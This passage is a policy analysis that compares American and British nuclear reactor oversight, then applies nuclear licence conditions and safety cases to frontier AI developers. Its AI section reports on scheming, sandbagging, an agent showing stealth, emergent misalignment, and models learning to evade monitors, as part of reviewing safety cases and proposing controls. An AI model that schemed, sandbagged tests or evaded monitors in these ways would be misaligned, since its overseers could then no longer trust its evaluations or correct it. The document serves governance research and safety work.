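The accidents in question are also too rare for a count of them to show whether safety improved. Many of the Magnox upgrades were meant to protect against an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years at a given site. Eight stations running for ten years amount to 80 station-years, so the chance that any of them would experience such an earthquake was about 0.8 per cent. Even if every station would have had an accident in that earthquake without the upgrades, and none would have had one with them, the accident record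 over those ten years would have looked the same with or without the upgrades in more than 99 cases out of 100.

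## US reactor oversight by indicators, and how it differs from the British approach

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, assesses each reactor every three months instead of requiring a review every ten years. It combines figures that the operator reports with the results of its own inspections, then uses a published table to decide how much attention to give the reactor. The NRC has used this system, the *Reactor Oversight Process* (ROP), since April 2000.

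### Why the NRC wanted a formula

The previous system relied on judgement. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when part of a reactor core in Pennsylvania melted, NRC staff began grading each plant every 12 to 24 months. Later, senior managers also met to choose plants for a "watch list". According to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), a plant on the list usually had to shut for one or two years to fix its problems, which could cost its owner $250–500 million. But regional offices treated similar plants differently, and a regional head could override the managers' decision.

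By the late 1990s, Congress, the public and the industry were complaining that the NRC's decisions were subjective and hard to predict. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, proposed measuring each plant with objective indicators and setting in advance the values at which the NRC would intervene. The NRC adopted much of this proposal, added inspections, and tested the combined system at eight sites for six months in 1999.

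### What the NRC measures

The ROP divides safety into seven *cornerstones*.

| Cornerstone | What it covers | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Faults that upset the plant | Unplanned shutdowns |
| Mitigating systems | Equipment that responds to a fault | Performance of emergency power supplies |
| Barrier integrity | Fuel cladding, coolant circuit and containment building | Leakage of reactor coolant |
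| Emergency preparedness | The operator's emergency plan | Performance in drills |
| Public radiation safety | Radioactive releases in normal operation | Problems with controlling effluent |
| Occupational radiation safety | Workers' exposure | Failures to control exposure |
| Security | Sabotage and theft | Not public |

Operators calculate the indicators themselves and report them every quarter. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public indicators. These cover only part of each cornerstone, so every plant also receives a fixed minimum of *baseline* inspections, in which inspectors examine what the indicators miss and check the reported figures. At least two resident inspectors are based at each operating plant, and specialists visit from regional offices.

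Three other subjects affect every cornerstone: human performance, how well the company finds and fixes its own problems, and whether workers feel free to raise concerns. The designers of the ROP did not score them. They assumed that a poor safety culture would eventually cause enough faults to cross a threshold, or that inspectors would notice the problems first.

### How a result gets its colour

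Each indicator and inspection finding is rated green, white, yellow or red. A green finding is a fault of very low importance that the company still has to correct. This differs from ONR's Green rating, which means that a site generally meets good practice.

The colour of a reactor safety finding depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage, or of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby could evacuate.

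| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage | Added yearly chance of a large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| White | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose inspectors discover that an emergency pump would not have started. According to a computer model of the plant, losing the pump raises the chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 a year. If the pump was broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the added risk is 1 in 50,000 and the finding is yellow. If it was broken for only 18 days, the added risk is about 1 in 200,000 and the finding is white. The colour can therefore depend on when the pump failed, which may be hard to establish. The company has good reason to argue about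 the date, and it can appeal the finding.

The NRC used the same kind of model to set the yellow and red thresholds for many indicators. It varied the indicator until the added chance of core damage reached 1 in 100,000 a year for yellow and 1 in 10,000 a year for red. A white indicator means only that the plant is outside the normal range for the industry. Faults in areas such as emergency planning cannot be expressed as a chance of core damage, so the NRC sets those thresholds according to the response it thinks a fault deserves.

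### Three unplanned shutdowns

One indicator counts unplanned *scrams* (rapid shutdowns of a running reactor) over the past four quarters. It scales the count to 7,000 hours of operation, roughly a year's total for a reactor that runs 80 per cent of the time. A reactor with three unplanned scrams in 6,000 hours scores 3 ÷ 6,000 × 7,000 = 3.5. This is above the long-standing threshold of 3.0, so the indicator turns from green to white. A reactor with three in 8,000 hours would score about 2.6 and stay green.

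The operator submits its figures about three weeks after the quarter ends. The NRC then looks up the result in the five-column *Action Matrix* in its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), which has been in force since May.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | All results green, apart from any white findings that the company identified itself | Baseline inspections only |
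| 2. Regulatory response | One or more other white results | Inspects the company's analysis of the causes |
| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result | Also checks for itself how far the problem extends, and whether safety culture contributed |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more yellow results, or one red | Makes a broad inspection that includes safety culture, and considers further orders |
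| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC is no longer confident that the company can protect the public | Orders the plant to shut down |

The reactor with three scrams moves from Column 1 to Column 2. Its owner has to find and correct the causes of the scrams, and inspectors then review that work. They might ask whether poor maintenance of the turbine controls caused all three scrams, even though a different part failed each time. A manager from the NRC's regional office discusses the results with the owner.

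By the next quarter the oldest scram may have dropped out of the calculation, and the indicator may be green again. The plant still doesn't return to Column 1, because the NRC opens a substitute white finding, which stays open until the inspectors are satisfied with the company's analysis. This rule prevents a company from avoiding the inspection by waiting for the indicator to recover.

If a plant reaches Column 4, the company normally has to explain itself to the NRC's commissioners within six months and pay outsiders to assess the plant's safety culture. The plant stays in Column 4 until the company has carried out a written list of improvements, even if all the plant's results have returned to green.

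The Action Matrix also restricts the regulator. Staff who want to depart from it need permission from the NRC's most senior official, who has to tell the commissioners. ONR has more freedom because it sets attention levels by judgement. When Hartlepool's performance declined, ONR suspended the planned inspections so that managers could focus on improvements, whereas under the matrix a plant in decline receives extra inspections on top of the usual ones.

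Some offences fall outside this system because risk is a poor measure of their seriousness. The NRC can fine a company for lying to inspectors or for punishing a worker who raised a safety concern, regardless of the effect on the chance of core damage.

### A hole in the reactor lid

The best-known failure of the ROP came less than two years after it began. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the steel lid of the reactor vessel when they found a cavity beside it, roughly the size of an American football. Boric acid in the reactor's cooling water had leaked through the crack for several years and eaten through the full thickness of the steel, more than 15 centimetres. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was left to hold in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

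The plant's indicators were green. One measured coolant leakage, but the leak through the nozzle was far too small to affect it. Other signs of the leak were rust-coloured particles, which kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors, and boric acid, which coated the air coolers inside the containment building. Staff repeatedly cleaned the filters and coolers without finding the source. No indicator counted clogged filters, and NRC inspectors who knew about some of these symptoms did not connect them.

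The indicators were only partly to blame, because NRC staff, using expert judgement, also missed a chance to catch the problem several weeks earlier. Other plants had already found cracked nozzles, and in August 2001 the NRC asked operators for information about theirs. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year, but then accepted the company's case for running until February 2002.

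The NRC graded the failure red. The plant did not restart until March 2004, and in 2005 the NRC fined its operator $5.45 million.

The NRC then required closer examination of reactor lids and paid more attention to how companies control boric acid. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023), its managers also began comparing their view of each plant with independent assessments to check whether the NRC's own process was missing something. These included assessments by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects its members.

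In 2006 the NRC gave safety culture a larger part in the ROP. If a site's findings repeatedly had the same kind of human or organisational cause, the NRC could raise this formally before the site crossed any threshold. A 2014 review concluded that these warnings had not predicted which plants would decline and had taken more effort than they were worth, so the NRC simplified the process.

The NRC simplified the process again in 2026. Inspectors now record only the broad area of a weakness. The NRC identifies a pattern when a site receives 20 findings about human performance in a year, or 12 about finding and fixing problems. It also expects to record fewer minor findings from now on, so sites will probably reach these thresholds less often. The commissioners have told staff to reconsider the thresholds.

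### Ninety green reactors out of 95

Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of the 95 reactors in the ROP finished 2025 in Column 1, the best category. That count includes Palisades in Michigan, which had not yet restarted after a long closure. The other five were in Column 2: Hope Creek, South Texas Project 2, V.C. Summer and both reactors at Watts Bar. No reactor was in a lower category.

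A score that nearly every plant passes is no longer much use for telling plants apart. The NRC also missed its own target for completing baseline inspections in 2025 because a lapse in government funding interrupted its work (Aird, 2026, *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*).

There is better evidence of improvement over a longer period. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, set out the figures for the commissioners as the NRC's executive director:

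- Events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60 per cent over 25 years.
- There were about half as many scrams a year from 2020 as in the first five years of the ROP, despite a slight recent rise.
- White, yellow and red findings were about 70 per cent less common from 2015 than in the previous 15 years.
- White, yellow and red indicators were 86 per cent less common over the same periods.

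Part of the fall in findings came from new thresholds for security. Thirteen reactors had also closed since 2000, but closures do not explain the trends, because King's staff found much the same trends for each operating reactor.

### The 38 per cent cut in inspection

King used this record to argue for less inspection. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had told the NRC to become more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump had ordered it to remove unnecessary burdens from the ROP. The NRC staff's plan would cut baseline inspection at a typical site by 38 per cent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). In March the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* confirmed that the reduction includes cuts made in 2025 and others then proposed for security inspections.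 The commissioners approved the security changes in April.

The staff looked for inspections that took many hours and found little. They merged overlapping procedures, had inspectors sample fewer items, and moved some work from regional specialists to resident inspectors. The separate procedure for checking indicators had rarely found an error that changed a plant's column, so they ended it and moved the essential checks into other inspections. They also proposed spending less time on boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse.

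The commissioners approved most of the plan on 25 March 2026 but changed two parts (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Staff had wanted to abolish the team inspection of how companies find and fix problems, but the commissioners kept a smaller version every three years. Staff had also proposed a new 175-hour engineering inspection every year, which the commissioners changed to every three years.

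Together these two decisions seem to make the cut larger than 38 per cent. Making the engineering inspection less frequent removes about 117 hours from the yearly average. Keeping the team inspection adds back 35 hours, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. If the rest of the staff's estimate holds, the average falls to about 1,163 hours, a cut of 42 per cent.

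Two of the five commissioners supported the plan with serious reservations. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* called part of the case for it misleading. Staff had found that inspection hours were only 7 per cent lower than in 2000, which suggested that inspection had not been reduced in line with better performance. But the hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, so the NRC had already cut them substantially. Crowell also regretted that staff had dropped a planned overhaul of the indicators, which might have shown where inspectors were no longer needed.

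In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) objected to judging an engineering inspection by the colour of its findings. Most findings are green because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing but still works. Marzano feared that making several cuts at once could turn a proactive process into a reactive one. Both commissioners wanted to keep a yearly engineering inspection, but the majority overruled them.

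Their objections are strong on this point. Fewer failures might mean that inspectors have less to find, but inspections may also be one reason there are fewer failures. King's figures cannot separate the two explanations, because every plant was inspected throughout the period. The corrosion at Davis-Besse was a dangerous fault that would not have worsened the trends in scrams and indicators.

Crowell also recalled a lesson from Three Mile Island, that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the existing ones. The NRC is again under pressure to license new reactors quickly. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which wants the NRC to be more efficient, warned that reform must not damage public confidence in the agency's independence.

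As a safeguard, the commissioners required staff to review the engineering inspection after two years and assess the combined effect of all the changes. Staff may restore inspections if safety declines significantly, but they would first have to detect the decline with fewer inspectors looking for it.

### When a white finding no longer counts

Another decision, in January 2026, changed the Action Matrix itself. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records two main changes. A white finding no longer moves a plant out of Column 1 if the company identified the problem itself, although inspectors still follow it up. Several white results together no longer move a plant into Column 3.

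There is a good argument for the first change, because under the old rule a company that searched hard for faults could bring extra inspections on itself, while one that searched less might stay in Column 1. One commissioner argued in a vote published by the NRC that the new rule encourages companies to find and fix problems promptly. Companies could, however, claim credit for faults that inspectors or a breakdown revealed, so the commissioners told staff to define "licensee-identified" clearly. The rule would not help the reactor with three scrams, because its white result comes from an indicator, not a finding.

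The second change is harder to defend. Suppose a plant has white findings on an emergency generator, a feed pump and a cooling water valve. Each adds only a little risk, but all three might come from one badly run maintenance department. The company still has to analyse them together, and the NRC reviews its analysis. But however many white results the plant has, it now stays in Column 2, where the inspection is narrower than in Column 3.

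The commissioners disagreed about this. Three of the five approved some of the January proposals and rejected others, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026). In statements published by the NRC, one voted against the proposal to stop adding up white results, and another approved only the other two changes to the assessment programme, writing that the Commission must first understand the cumulative effects.

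The Reactor Oversight Process (ROP) has never been good at assessing how small problems add up. When the commissioners approved its design in 1999, they told staff to stop looking for a way to calculate the combined risk of many minor findings. A periodic safety review, by contrast, includes a global assessment whose purpose is to consider such findings together.

### Why the NRC does without ten-yearly reviews

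The NRC argues that it reviews plants all the time. When it learns of a new hazard, it can write a rule or issue an order for every affected plant without waiting for a review date. Inspectors continuously check that each plant meets its requirements, and licence renewal covers the slower effects of ageing.

An American operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the operator can apply to extend it by 20 years at a time. In its rule on renewal, the NRC assumes that everyday regulation already keeps the design of each plant acceptably safe, with ageing as the main possible exception. The operator therefore has to show how it will manage ageing in long-lived parts such as the reactor vessel, pipes, cables and concrete. Unlike a British licensee, it does not have to compare the whole design with the standards for a new plant.

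This matters in practice when knowledge of a hazard changes. After Fukushima, the NRC had every plant recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards by modern methods, so American operators did face a systematic reassessment of one subject. But in January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop a requirement to protect emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards from a new rule, and to deal with each plant separately instead. At Sizewell B in 2025, ONR told EDF both to recalculate several hazards and to show that the station could cope with the results.

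The American argument is still serious, because many of the problems that Chopra and colleagues saw in foreign reviews had also been found at American plants. The NRC can also act faster than a ten-year cycle allows. However, the argument depends on thorough inspection, so it weakens as the NRC cuts inspection hours.

### The backfit rule

The NRC can't always demand an upgrade when it finds that an old plant falls short of a newer standard. Under the *backfit rule*, section 50.109 of the federal nuclear regulations, it normally has to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would substantially increase protection, and that this increase justifies the cost.

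The NRC need not weigh costs, however, if a plant breaks an existing requirement or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum the law demands. A federal court insisted on the second exception in 1987, when it struck down an earlier version of the rule for leaving room to consider costs even in adequate-protection cases.

Under Britain's ALARP test, the licensee bears the burden of proof. Suppose an upgrade would cost £800,000 and bring benefits to the public worth £500,000. If the risk is low, ONR's inspectors might use a disproportion factor of about 2, so the licensee should make the upgrade unless it costs more than £1 million. The NRC could not normally order the same upgrade, because the cost exceeds the benefit. The British licensee also has to look for such upgrades itself, whereas an American operator can wait for the NRC to make a case.

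The rule affected the response to Fukushima. The NRC used the adequate protection exception to order portable pumps and generators for every plant. Its staff also recommended filtered vents for 31 older boiling water reactors, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release pressure from a damaged containment building. They accepted that the calculated benefits were smaller than the cost, but thought the extra layer of protection was worth having. The commissioners ordered stronger vents without requiring filters, and in 2015 they ended work on a rule that might have required them.

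The backfit rule protects companies against the ratchet that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce criticised in Britain, in which each improvement becomes the next minimum. It also means that two American reactors of different ages can lawfully have quite different levels of protection for a long time. The NRC has been rewriting large parts of its regulations under the president's order, including the part that contains the backfit rule, so the details may change.

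### Two systems that borrow from each other

The American and British systems differ in emphasis. American operators keep a detailed safety analysis of each plant, and the NRC grades findings using the same kind of probabilistic models as a British safety case. British companies track indicators, and ONR has asked reviewers to check whether senior managers watch the right ones. Britain's Sizewell B plant has operating limits in an American format. Both regulators have inspectors who know each site well, and either can order a plant to shut down without waiting for a review or an indicator.

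The systems also fail in different ways. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's measurements looked good, but it missed a problem that nobody was measuring. At Sizewell B, EDF had a formal duty to compare the station with modern standards and did part of the comparison badly, but ONR found the gap when it assessed the review. A regulator could combine frequent indicators with a periodic review, though it would have to pay for both.

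| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues for safety | The licensee, in a safety case that it owns and has to keep up to date | The operator shows that it meets the NRC's requirements, and the NRC has to justify most new ones |
| What triggers action | Inspectors' judgement, a breach of a condition, a hold point or a shortfall in a review | A colour threshold, which leads to a set response in the Action Matrix, or a breach of the rules |
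| How old plants meet new standards | The licensee compares the plant with current standards about every ten years and makes every reasonably practicable improvement | The NRC issues rules and orders, subject to the backfit rule, and examines ageing when it renews a licence |
| What the system tends to miss | Decline between reviews, slow follow-up, and weak arguments in parts of the case that nobody samples | Problems that no indicator measures, small faults that add up, and designs that comply but have become outdated |
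| What it needs from the regulator | Specialists who can challenge a company's argument, and the will to enforce deadlines | Reliable data, good risk models, enough inspectors to look beyond the data, and the discipline to follow the matrix |

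## Licence conditions and safety cases for AI developers

Britain requires a reactor operator to argue that its reactor is safe, and the operator cannot proceed past certain points until ONR accepts the argument. There is no similar requirement for *frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, but only with the developers' cooperation. It cannot insist on seeing a model before release, or act when it disagrees with the developer about the risk.

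The Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's regulation of AI, and nuclear licences already cover several of these areas for reactors. For AI, Britain lacks definitions of acceptable risk, controls on how developers use models internally, a requirement for safety evidence before release and a power to halt deployment. The Committee also thought a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm might be necessary. Such a duty would resemble the general duty in the 1974 Act.

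Ministers have accepted some of the principles but not the legislation. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A week later, Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a law requiring independent tests. He feared that Britain could lose access to models developed overseas if it acted alone. The government wants to seek international agreement first, during its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

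### Proposals that borrow from nuclear regulation

Writers on AI regulation often mention nuclear power, but few propose anything as specific as a site licence, and proposals built on ONR's conditions are hard to find. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of this literature, found that researchers interested in domestic safety rules tend to draw on nuclear power together with aviation, medicines and finance. One of them, Wasil, recommends *affirmative safety*, under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. British law also puts the burden of proof on the company, but it requires a licensee that meets the threshold to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

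*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a gradual route to something like nuclear permissioning. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case before each run, as companies do before building a nuclear plant, and eventually they might need the regulator's approval. A large training run is a sensible point for a check because it is expensive and the company plans it well ahead.

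ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to go straight to licensing frontier developers, by turning AISI into a statutory regulator. In a version of the plan written for any country, it proposes three tiers of licence, including one for training any model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The applicant would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk.

An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is more prescriptive. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, rather like the NRC's resident inspectors. A developer would have less to justify than a British licensee, because the government would already have chosen the safeguards.

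Anthropic has proposed a bill that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*). The bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

### AI safety cases since 2024

Two 2024 papers helped shape the current debate. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer might make: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, it is trustworthy despite being capable of causing one, or other credible AI systems judge it safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues adapted a definition of a safety case from British defence, close to the one ONR uses. They wanted each case to state its objective and scope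 as well as its arguments and evidence.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues recommended that AI regulation start with broad principles, because nobody yet knew which detailed rules would work. They also recommended that regulators closely monitor how developers applied the principles and urgently build up their own expertise. More specific rules would probably follow as practice matured. This supports goal-setting regulation, but only if the regulator is strong enough to challenge how developers propose to meet the goals.

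AISI made safety cases a research subject in the same year. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes templates that AISI researchers later drafted, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks and another for arguments that rely on controls. The paper criticises work on AI alignment for rarely treating the safety case as a tool for reducing risk throughout a system's life. A nuclear safety case covers the plant's whole life, whereas many AI cases address a single decision to deploy.

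### What the Gemini 2.5 Pro case could not show

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a detailed safety case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and *situational awareness*, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it, to cause severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro had performed poorly on tests of these abilities, so the company concluded that it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

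*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the case for being unusually explicit about its reasoning and weaknesses, but could not establish some basic facts.

The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. A British inspector would expect to know all of this before looking at any test results.

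The reviewers also criticised the first branch, citing two failures that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. But Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and both events were accidents, while the safety case concerned deliberate scheming. The CrowdStrike example still weakens the argument, because a scheming model might need to get only one bad change past its overseers, and discovering it afterwards would be too late.

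On the second branch, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the abilities the tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard they thought appropriate for a deployment decision, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe. They had limited contact with Google DeepMind, so some of the missing material may exist inside the company. Still, their review shows that an outsider with modest resources can find important gaps in an AI safety case.

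Cases of this kind may also not hold for long. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that developers will probably no longer be able to claim inability for their most capable models, citing the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It adds that the Gemini case really relied on Google's oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. A case based on alignment would argue that the model is safe in any setting because it is not disposed to cause harm. According to the paper, there was no known case of this type as of August 2026.

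### How existing rules compare with the British formula

The core of a British licence condition is the duty to "make and implement adequate arrangements". Existing AI rules contain parts of that duty.

| Rules | Who sets the goal | Who judges adequacy | Who can stop training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act sets a general duty, and the company proposes the level of risk it will accept | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, but nobody needs its consent to train or release one |
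| California's SB 53 | The company, on subjects listed in the law | Nobody approves the company's framework | No regulator has a specific power to do so |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company, on subjects listed in the law | A new state office will oversee compliance, without approving models | No regulator has a specific power to do so |
| Company safety frameworks | The company | The company, sometimes with outside reviewers | The company |
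| British nuclear licence | Parliament and ONR | The licensee, then ONR | ONR, through hold points and directions |

The European Union's rules come closest to the British approach. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable models. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signatories define the risks they will accept, justify their choices and give the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. Other companies have to show that they comply in some other way, much as a British nuclear licensee may depart from relevant good practice if its own solution is adequate. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15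 million, whichever is higher.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The British formula is similar but also requires a licensee's arrangements to be "adequate". Without that requirement, SB 53 mainly catches companies that break their own frameworks. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company skips a test it promised in its framework, but may have nothing to enforce if the company never promised a useful test. The company can also change its framework without permission, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

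*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance far beyond the state. New York has already followed California's approach. Its RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025, would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the Act close to SB 53. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Congress could override both state laws.

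Company frameworks set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company would then apply. They can be more detailed than the law, but the company can withdraw its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, and made its willingness to pause depend partly on what competitors were doing. A nuclear licensee that wanted to relax an approved arrangement would need ONR's approval.

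### Licence condition 22 for an AI developer

None of these rules has a hold point like the one that ONR can set before a licensee modifies its plant under LC22. Rewritten for an AI developer, the condition might read as follows:

1. The developer shall make and implement adequate arrangements to control any change to a frontier model, or to the systems around it, that may affect safety.
2. The developer shall submit for approval any part of these arrangements that the regulator specifies, and shall not alter an approved part without permission.
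3. The arrangements shall classify changes by their importance to safety and, where appropriate, divide them into stages.
4. If the regulator so specifies, the developer shall not start a change, or move to its next stage, without consent.
5. The developer shall justify the safety of each change in adequate documents and, where appropriate, send them to the regulator.
6. If the regulator so directs, the developer shall halt a change and shall not resume it without consent.

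The developer would then write its own classification scheme, which might resemble this one. As at a nuclear site, it would classify each change by what could happen if the safeguards failed.

| Class | Possible harm | Example | Documents | Who permits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Severe harm outside the company | Training a much more capable model | Full safety case, independent review and advice from a safety committee | The regulator, at each hold point |
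| B | Serious harm inside the company, little outside | Letting an AI agent edit internal records | Revised safety case and independent review | Senior managers, who inform the regulator |
| C | Minor harm | Changing how a weak model summarises documents | Short assessment and test results | The responsible manager |
| D | No credible harm | Redesigning a billing page | A record of the change | The team |

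Suppose a developer has a model that helps its engineers write software. The developer wants to train the model further on long programming and security tasks, use it to improve the company's own training code, sell access to it and eventually publish its *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. This is a Class A change with four stages.

Before training, the developer would submit a forecast of the model's abilities, a test plan and a description of how it would prevent theft of the weights. Before using the model internally, the developer would add the test results and show that its controls would work even if the model tried to evade them. The safety case for selling access would cover misuse by customers. The safety case for publishing the weights would have to assume that somebody removes every safeguard, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model.

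The regulator could set hold points before all four stages. The hold point before publication is the easiest to justify because a mistake may be impossible to correct afterwards, which is also why ONR has one before the first structural concrete is poured. The one before internal use matters because an agent that can alter training code might affect later models before any customer has seen it.

### Where the wording strains

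LC22 covers changes to "existing plant", while other conditions cover construction and commissioning. A new AI model may be partly a modification of an old one and partly new. If the developer could choose the label, it might call a major training run an upgrade to escape a stricter condition. The redraft avoids this by covering any change to a model. But training changes a model's weights many thousands of times, so the regulator would have to treat a whole run as one change and decide how far the developer could depart from the plan before needing fresh consent.

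The original condition also covers experiments, which ONR defines as any test or non-routine activity other than commissioning and maintenance. Such experiments are fairly unusual at a power station, but research staff at an AI company run them every day. A condition that covered all of them would overwhelm the regulator with paperwork, but exempting research could leave out the most dangerous training runs.

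Classification is harder still, because training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on others, whereas an engineer can usually trace which systems depend on a pump. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and the model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. A developer might have put that training in Class C based on its subject alone.

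Assuming that every safeguard fails creates the opposite problem, because almost any change to a model that could help somebody build a weapon without its safeguards would fall into Class A. ONR allows some existing nuclear sites limited credit for proven safety systems that a modification clearly does not affect. An AI developer could claim similar credit for a program that monitors the model, but further training might make the model better at evading the monitor, so the developer would have to test the model and monitor together first.

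Slow approval is another difficulty. If the regulator needed ONR's usual three months for a decision and a developer updated a model every two weeks, six more updates would be waiting by the time the first was decided. Derived powers could help. The developer's own procedure could specify the few kinds of update that need the regulator's agreement, set limits within which the rest may go ahead, and let the regulator call in any update that worries it.

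The power to order a halt works fairly well for AI developers. A company can pause a training run and save its progress, and the paused model needs no equivalent of the cooling that a reactor's decay heat requires after shutdown. The company can also switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though this would harm customers who depend on it. Once the weights are public, the regulator can order the developer to stop distributing them but cannot recover the copies.

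### Do developers know enough to own the case?

Robens's argument about factories and mines also applies to AI, because the developer knows how it trained the model, what its tests found and who inside the company uses it. Barrett and colleagues spent much of their time reconstructing information that Google DeepMind's staff could have supplied. A duty to write a safety case would force the company to assemble that information, and a right of access would let the regulator see it.

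Robens assumed that the people who create a risk understand it, but AI developers do not design a model's behaviour line by line, and often cannot explain why it gives a particular answer. They also control most of the evidence. Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some secrecy may be justified, but at least the regulator would need to read the full version.

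The speed of change in AI is a stronger reason to set goals. A rule written in 2024 might have required every developer to prove that its model was incapable of serious harm. If inability arguments no longer work for the most capable models, a duty to justify safety would still make sense, but that rule would now be impossible to meet and might stop a developer from relying on better controls instead.

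A goal can also be impossible to meet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of its time, and that a watertight case may still be impossible when such models become feasible to train. It still argues that the developer should bear the burden of proof. If LC23's requirement for an adequate safety case were applied literally to AI, the most advanced training would have to halt until safety research caught up. A regulator under pressure to avoid a halt might accept weak cases, so Parliament would need to decide in advance what happens when no adequate case exists.

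### Missing standards and failure rates

AI lacks the decades of good practice that give "adequate" its meaning at a nuclear site. When ONR arranged a trial with the Environment Agency on how to regulate two uses of AI in the nuclear industry, it noted that there was little established good practice for regulating AI. That trial concerned AI as a tool at nuclear sites. Frontier developers, whose products can do a very wide range of tasks on a computer, have even less good practice to follow.

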